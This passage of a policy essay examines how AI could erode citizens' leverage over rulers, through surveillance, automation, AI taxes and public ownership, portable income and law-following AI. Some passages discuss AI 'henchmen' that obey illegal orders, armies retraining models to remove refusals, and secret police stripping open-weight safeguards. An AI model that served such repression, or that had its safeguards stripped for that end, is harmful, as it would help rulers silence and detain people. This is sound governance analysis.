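When the border is closed, monitoring and automation together silence people whom neither would silence alone. With the border open and q_C at 0.2, either one would silence them. The result also depends on the numbers chosen, because even with the border closed, monitoring alone would silence them if it raised w above 0.45, as would automation alone if it raised q_L above 0.8.

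The ruler in the last row would get 0.7 if his people left, so he still gains by keeping them. Real rulers can also treat some people differently from others, and good records make it easier to let critics leave while keeping engineers who are hard to replace.

### Can monitoring replace complaints?

Hirschman valued voice partly because leaders learn from it what is wrong. A ruler who could learn this by watching people might fix problems before anyone had to protest. King and colleagues mention research suggesting that authoritarian governments sometimes tolerate small protests because the protests reveal which communities are unhappy.

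China's experience with air pollution shows how well monitoring can work. Local officials used to report their own pollution figures, and their careers depended partly on the results. In 2013 and 2014 the central government installed monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by about 35 percent, presumably because officials could no longer underreport them. The government was already determined to clean up the air, and pollution fell substantially over the following years.

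People's opinions are harder to measure because people can hide them. When surveys ask Chinese citizens directly, more than 90 percent say they support the government. To hide individual answers, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. By comparing lists with and without a statement about the Communist Party, they estimated support at between 50 and 70 percent. AI that reads private messages may reveal some of the opinions people hide in surveys, but people who know it is reading their messages will be careful there too.

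Local officials may also suppress bad news. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid. Central monitoring could expose such behavior, as it did with pollution, unless local officials control the monitoring.

Even a ruler with accurate information needs a reason to act on it. In an experiment by Mark Buntaine and colleagues (2024), volunteers in China reported factories that had exceeded pollution limits, either privately to regulators or in public posts on the social network Weibo. The public appeals reduced later violations by 62 percent, while the private ones had little effect. The regulators received the same information either way, so most of the difference came from other people being able to see the appeals.

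Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, so some officials in this autocracy did respond to voice. Mentioning that people might act together, an implied threat, raised the share by 8 to 10 percentage points.

China's government surely knew by the autumn of 2022 that many people were tired of its Covid restrictions. It dropped most of them in December, within two weeks of protests in many cities. The virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering, so the protests were only part of the reason. China had hundreds of millions of cameras when the protests took place, which shows that monitoring can fail to prevent protest when many people are angry about the same thing at once.

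Monitoring can therefore replace complaints about problems that a ruler wants to fix anyway. It is less likely to help when he benefits from the problem or would have to give something up to fix it. In Xu's study, county governments with better surveillance spent less on welfare than they would have without it. One would expect them to spend more if they had used the information to serve people.

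### When citizens do the watching

Citizens can use the same technology against their governments. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's phone video, which showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, led to protests across the United States and helped convict the officer of murder. AI can also search more evidence than people could by hand. Amazon Mining Watch, for example, uses it to find gold mines, many of them illegal, in satellite images of the rainforest.

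Phones and social networks also make it easier to organize, through the kind of communication that China's censors tried to stop. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied VK, a Russian social network that first spread among its founder's fellow students in St. Petersburg. Cities that happened to send more students to study alongside him later had more VK users. Protests against election fraud in 2011 were larger in those cities, with about 19 percent more protesters for every 10 percent more users. VK seems to have helped people coordinate without making them more critical of the government.

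In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people, already angry about corruption, protested in the streets, and the police killed 19 people on the first day. The prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of people then used Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to discuss who should lead an interim government.

Encryption can hide what people write, but it can't hide their phones' locations or keep an informer out of a group chat. Governments can also push people toward services that are easier to monitor. In August 2025 Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required sellers to install the state-backed messaging app Max on new phones.

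*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) models a contest between rulers and their opponents in which technology helps both sides. Rulers in the model can repress people before a protest begins, and better technology may strengthen their control overall. One likely reason is that organizers must reach many people, any of whom may expose them, while the police may only need to find a few organizers.

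Citizens can also prove that their government is lying and still fail to remove it. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, volunteers photographed or scanned the printed results from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, and the opposition published them online. These results showed that Nicolás Maduro had lost by more than two to one. The security forces stayed loyal to him and arrested about 2,000 people, and in January 2025 he began another term.

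## What could keep exit and voice effective?

Maduro could ignore the voting records because the security forces still obeyed him. Some proposals to protect people from such rulers in an age of AI would keep rulers dependent on ordinary people, make leaving more worthwhile, or make speaking up easier. Others would rely on rules instead, because people may lose their leverage.

Gehlbach's model gives a rough idea of what these changes could achieve. The table starts from the case where AI does most of the citizens' work.

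| Case | q_C | q_L | w | Citizens end up with | Leaders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Leaving is worth more | 0.28 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Voice is cheaper | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Leaders need people more | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Leaders need people more and voice is cheaper | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, but citizens gain only 0.03 from easier voice when leaders barely need them, and 0.08 when leaders need them more.

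### Owning and taxing AI

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of America's leading AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the shares and could oppose decisions likely to destroy many jobs.

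The fund could pay out 5 percent of its value each year. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) cites an estimate of $7 trillion for the portfolio, so the payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. Sanders expects a first dividend of about that size, but paying that much would leave almost nothing for the schools, housing and health care he also wants the fund to support. The fund couldn't sell its shares to raise money, and many AI companies don't yet make profits from which to pay it dividends. Cameron objects that such companies are a poor match for the oil industry behind funds like Norway's and Alaska's.

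Public ownership of big AI companies is popular, according to a survey about making them hand over half their stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump has said he likes the idea of a public stake, and his administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies contribute 5 percent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A government that owns part of a company loses money when it restricts that company, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation.

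Sanders's plan would give people income, but the leverage would go mainly to the president who chose the seven-member board. The board would have a large say over companies whose models might one day run the army.

Other proposals would tax AI without changing who owns it, to make up for lost taxes on labor. Taxes on labor provide about three quarters of federal revenue, according to Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*. A House bill would tax major AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that models process, or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

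*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting a token tax where people use AI, so that countries without AI companies could benefit too. Cloud providers would count the tokens, fall back on a standard rate if counting failed, and inspect the system as a last resort. France has taxed large digital companies in a similar way since 2019, but Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

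A small token tax wouldn't replace much of the lost revenue. Suppose a clerk costs a company $60,000 a year and the job brings in $15,000 in taxes. If the company replaces the clerk with an AI service that costs $10,000 a year, a 2 percent token tax would recover $200. Taxing the $50,000 saving as profit at the federal rate of 21 percent would recover $10,500, provided the company kept the saving instead of lowering its prices. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, so the company would pay no token tax under their version. They also consider it an unsolved problem how to tax companies that run models on their own computers, since nobody bills those companies for tokens.

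Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which improves the chances of an AI tax from January, but they don't have enough seats to override a veto on their own.

### When the state pays everyone's income

Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that redistribution can shift the burden from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the government gains leverage over them because it can threaten to stop the payments.

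Irwin and colleagues also fear that states that depend on AI revenue would neglect their citizens. Yet a successful token tax would create that dependence, and although it could keep people out of poverty, it wouldn't make the government need them.

Alaska shows how easily a government can cut such payments. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from it. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by half, to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could set the amount each year. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature usually paid less than the old formula required. The dividend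 was $1,000 in 2025, while the fund held more than $80 billion.

Alaskans had votes, jobs and 49 other states to move to, but their government still reduced the payments. People who had only the payments would be in a much weaker position.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested universal capital accounts as one option, according to Roll Call. An account in someone's own name is harder to take away than a yearly payment, because the government has to seize it openly. Such accounts can still be lost, as in 2008, when Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth about $30 billion.

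### Human approval for force and detention

A law could keep rulers dependent on people by requiring a human to approve every use of force and every detention. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long wanted something like this. American military policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, but it does not require human approval of each strike. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

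Human approval can become a formality. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. The army replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

A ruler might also need very few people to approve arrests. At one minute per case, three loyal officials could approve 1,440 in an eight-hour day. The approval requirement would restrain him more if many judges whom he couldn't dismiss shared the decisions.

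### Somewhere to go

International law gives people the right to leave any country but the right to enter only their own. The European Union lets its citizens move among its 27 member countries, but after three months they generally have to be working, studying, able to support themselves, or looking for work with a real chance of finding it. If AI put people out of work permanently, they could lose this right when they most needed it.

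The EU has also admitted people without asking whether they could support themselves. In March 2022 it offered protection to people fleeing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and more than 4 million now live there under this arrangement. Governments did this out of sympathy and a shared fear of Russia. People leaving a merely neglectful government couldn't count on those motives.

Other countries would be more willing to admit people who brought an income with them. Some states already pay pensions to people who move abroad. The United States pays Social Security to retired citizens in most of the world, while Britain pays pensions in Canada and Australia but doesn't raise them with prices there.

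In Gehlbach's model, a portable income can help people even if their leaders don't need them. Suppose the state must keep paying citizens 0.15 after they leave. In the case without safeguards, this raises their exit value from 0.2 to 0.35 and lowers the leaders' payoff without them from 0.7 to 0.55. Leaders then gain by offering silent citizens 0.35 to stay. If citizens had the same exit value but the state had no duty to pay them, leaders would prefer to let them go. But somebody would have to make the state pay people who had left and might no longer be able to vote there.

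People and governments also need an alternative if an AI company treats them badly. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source product.

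Anyone with suitable computers can download and run an open-weight AI model, and its developer can't switch off those copies. This protects a dissident group from being cut off by the developer, but it lets a secret police force remove the model's safeguards. Users also need to be able to take their data to another assistant, because one that has managed someone's affairs for years is hard to replace.

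Having several suppliers can also help a government escape a company's restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the military that it said included similar limits. If OpenAI had agreed without such limits, Anthropic's refusal would have made little difference to what the military could do.

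### Private conversations and loyal assistants

Billions of people already encrypt their messages by using WhatsApp. Governments object that encryption also protects criminals. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British users its most secure cloud storage after the government reportedly demanded access.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this violated EU law, but nobody blocked it before the march in June. More than 100,000 people came, far more than usual, and the size of the crowd probably protected them better than the AI Act did. The police later said they wouldn't punish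 the participants.

Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, American police have generally needed a warrant to get someone's past phone locations from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from brokers. Ramzanali's list includes taxes on data brokers and surveillance data, which could make this kind of monitoring more expensive.

AI can also make voice easier to exercise. Drago and Laine want developers to align AI with individual users in the long run. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argued in 2025 for "agent advocates", assistants that users control, and warned that big platforms would otherwise supply assistants that served the platforms' interests. Such an assistant could help someone appeal against the loss of a disability pension, and could also find others with the same complaint who want to meet.

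There is some evidence that AI can help people act as a group. In experiments published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, small groups of people in Britain discussed political questions, and an AI system drafted statements of what each group could agree on. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

But that system belonged to Google, and most people's assistants also run on a company's computers. The company may have to keep or hand over what users tell it. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, because of a copyright lawsuit. An organizer would be safer with an assistant that runs on her own computer, though it might be less capable.

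If complaining takes almost no effort, officials may also stop taking complaints seriously. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. If AI can write a million convincing letters, officials will learn much more from a crowd outside the ministry than from their mail.

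### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders. They call agents that are loyal but not law-following "AI henchmen". A government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people, some of whom would object.

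Employees have to follow their employer's instructions, but not illegal ones, and they can't escape liability by saying that the boss gave the order. The proposal extends this old principle to AI agents. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build obedience to the law into its design. They compare this approach to a speed bump, which slows drivers down without the threat of a fine.

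Designing AI agents to obey the law matters most in government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits over harm already done. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them power.

Today's models can read laws directly, so programmers don't have to translate them into code, as earlier scholars assumed they would. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to look up new laws and consult lawyers in hard cases. Many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent did the forbidden thing when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

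Laws written for people may still leave gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when a person does them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may watch one passer-by in the street, but an AI system could watch everyone in the city.

A ruler who controls the legislature can make an unjust arrest legal. A law-following AI agent might then make an arrest that a soldier would have refused to make. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents also obey core parts of the constitution, which helps if the constitution is hard to change and the courts are independent.

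According to O'Keefe and colleagues, AI companies already tell their models to obey the law, but the broad legal duty these researchers propose has not been enacted and would be hard to enforce. Nobody can yet prove that a model will refuse every illegal order, and an army with its own copy could retrain it.

Governments could make such retraining harder by dividing control, for instance by requiring a court's consent before the army changes its models. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a broader system of checks and balances among people, states, companies and advanced AI systems, based on federalism and the separation of powers. They treat the AI systems as a separate center of power. Their proposal presupposes a liberal democracy, as they acknowledge, so it offers little to people in the countries that most need such checks.

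Courts depend on people to carry out their decisions. After South Korea's president declared martial law, a court issued a warrant for his arrest. Investigators tried to arrest him on January 3, 2025, but his guards blocked them. When the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside and let them arrest him. If machines that obeyed only the president had guarded him, the warrant would have been useless unless someone else could switch them off.

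### Pressure from rival countries

Even a government that respects its people may abandon safeguards if it thinks a rival will gain by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rivalry to push countries to give AI more power. Similarly, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

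Human approval is most at risk on the battlefield, where a delay of a few seconds could lose a fight. Requiring a judge to approve arrests at home would do little to weaken a country against a foreign army. Protecting the privacy of peaceful organizers would also do little harm, although security services would probably disagree. A government could therefore automate its air defenses and keep its police human, but it would still need to ensure that nobody could use the military's machines at home.

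Taxes on AI are more exposed to competition between countries, because companies can move data centers and profits abroad. A tax collected where customers live is harder to avoid, but a powerful country may retaliate on behalf of its companies, as the United States did against Canada. Countries could agree on a common tax, though the global minimum tax on corporations shows how hard such agreements are to maintain.

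### Acting while people still have leverage

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass a token tax before they lose all incentive to do so. The same reasoning applies to most of these protections. Workers can still strike, and democratic governments still need their taxes, so people have a better chance of winning new rights now than after AI has replaced them.

It is less clear that such rights would last. Norwegians could vote long before their country found oil, and their experience suggests that people who already have leverage can stop politicians from misusing a windfall. The limit on spending from the oil fund is only a guideline, though, which parliament could drop by a simple majority. Norwegians also still have leverage, because their government depends on their work and taxes, so their experience doesn't show whether protections survive after people lose it.

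The history of black voters in the American South is more worrying. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race, and repealing it would have required another amendment, which is extremely difficult to pass. But the federal government largely stopped enforcing it after the 1870s, and southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and violence to keep black people from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, even though the amendment was still in force. Making it effective across the South took decades of protest and a federal law in 1965.

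That is a reason to prioritize protections that preserve leverage, such as human police, independent courts and private communication. A constitutional promise of income would be worth much less without people able to enforce it. These protections are also less likely than a token tax to become obsolete. Developers may stop billing by the token within a few years, and a tax written into a constitution would be hard to update.
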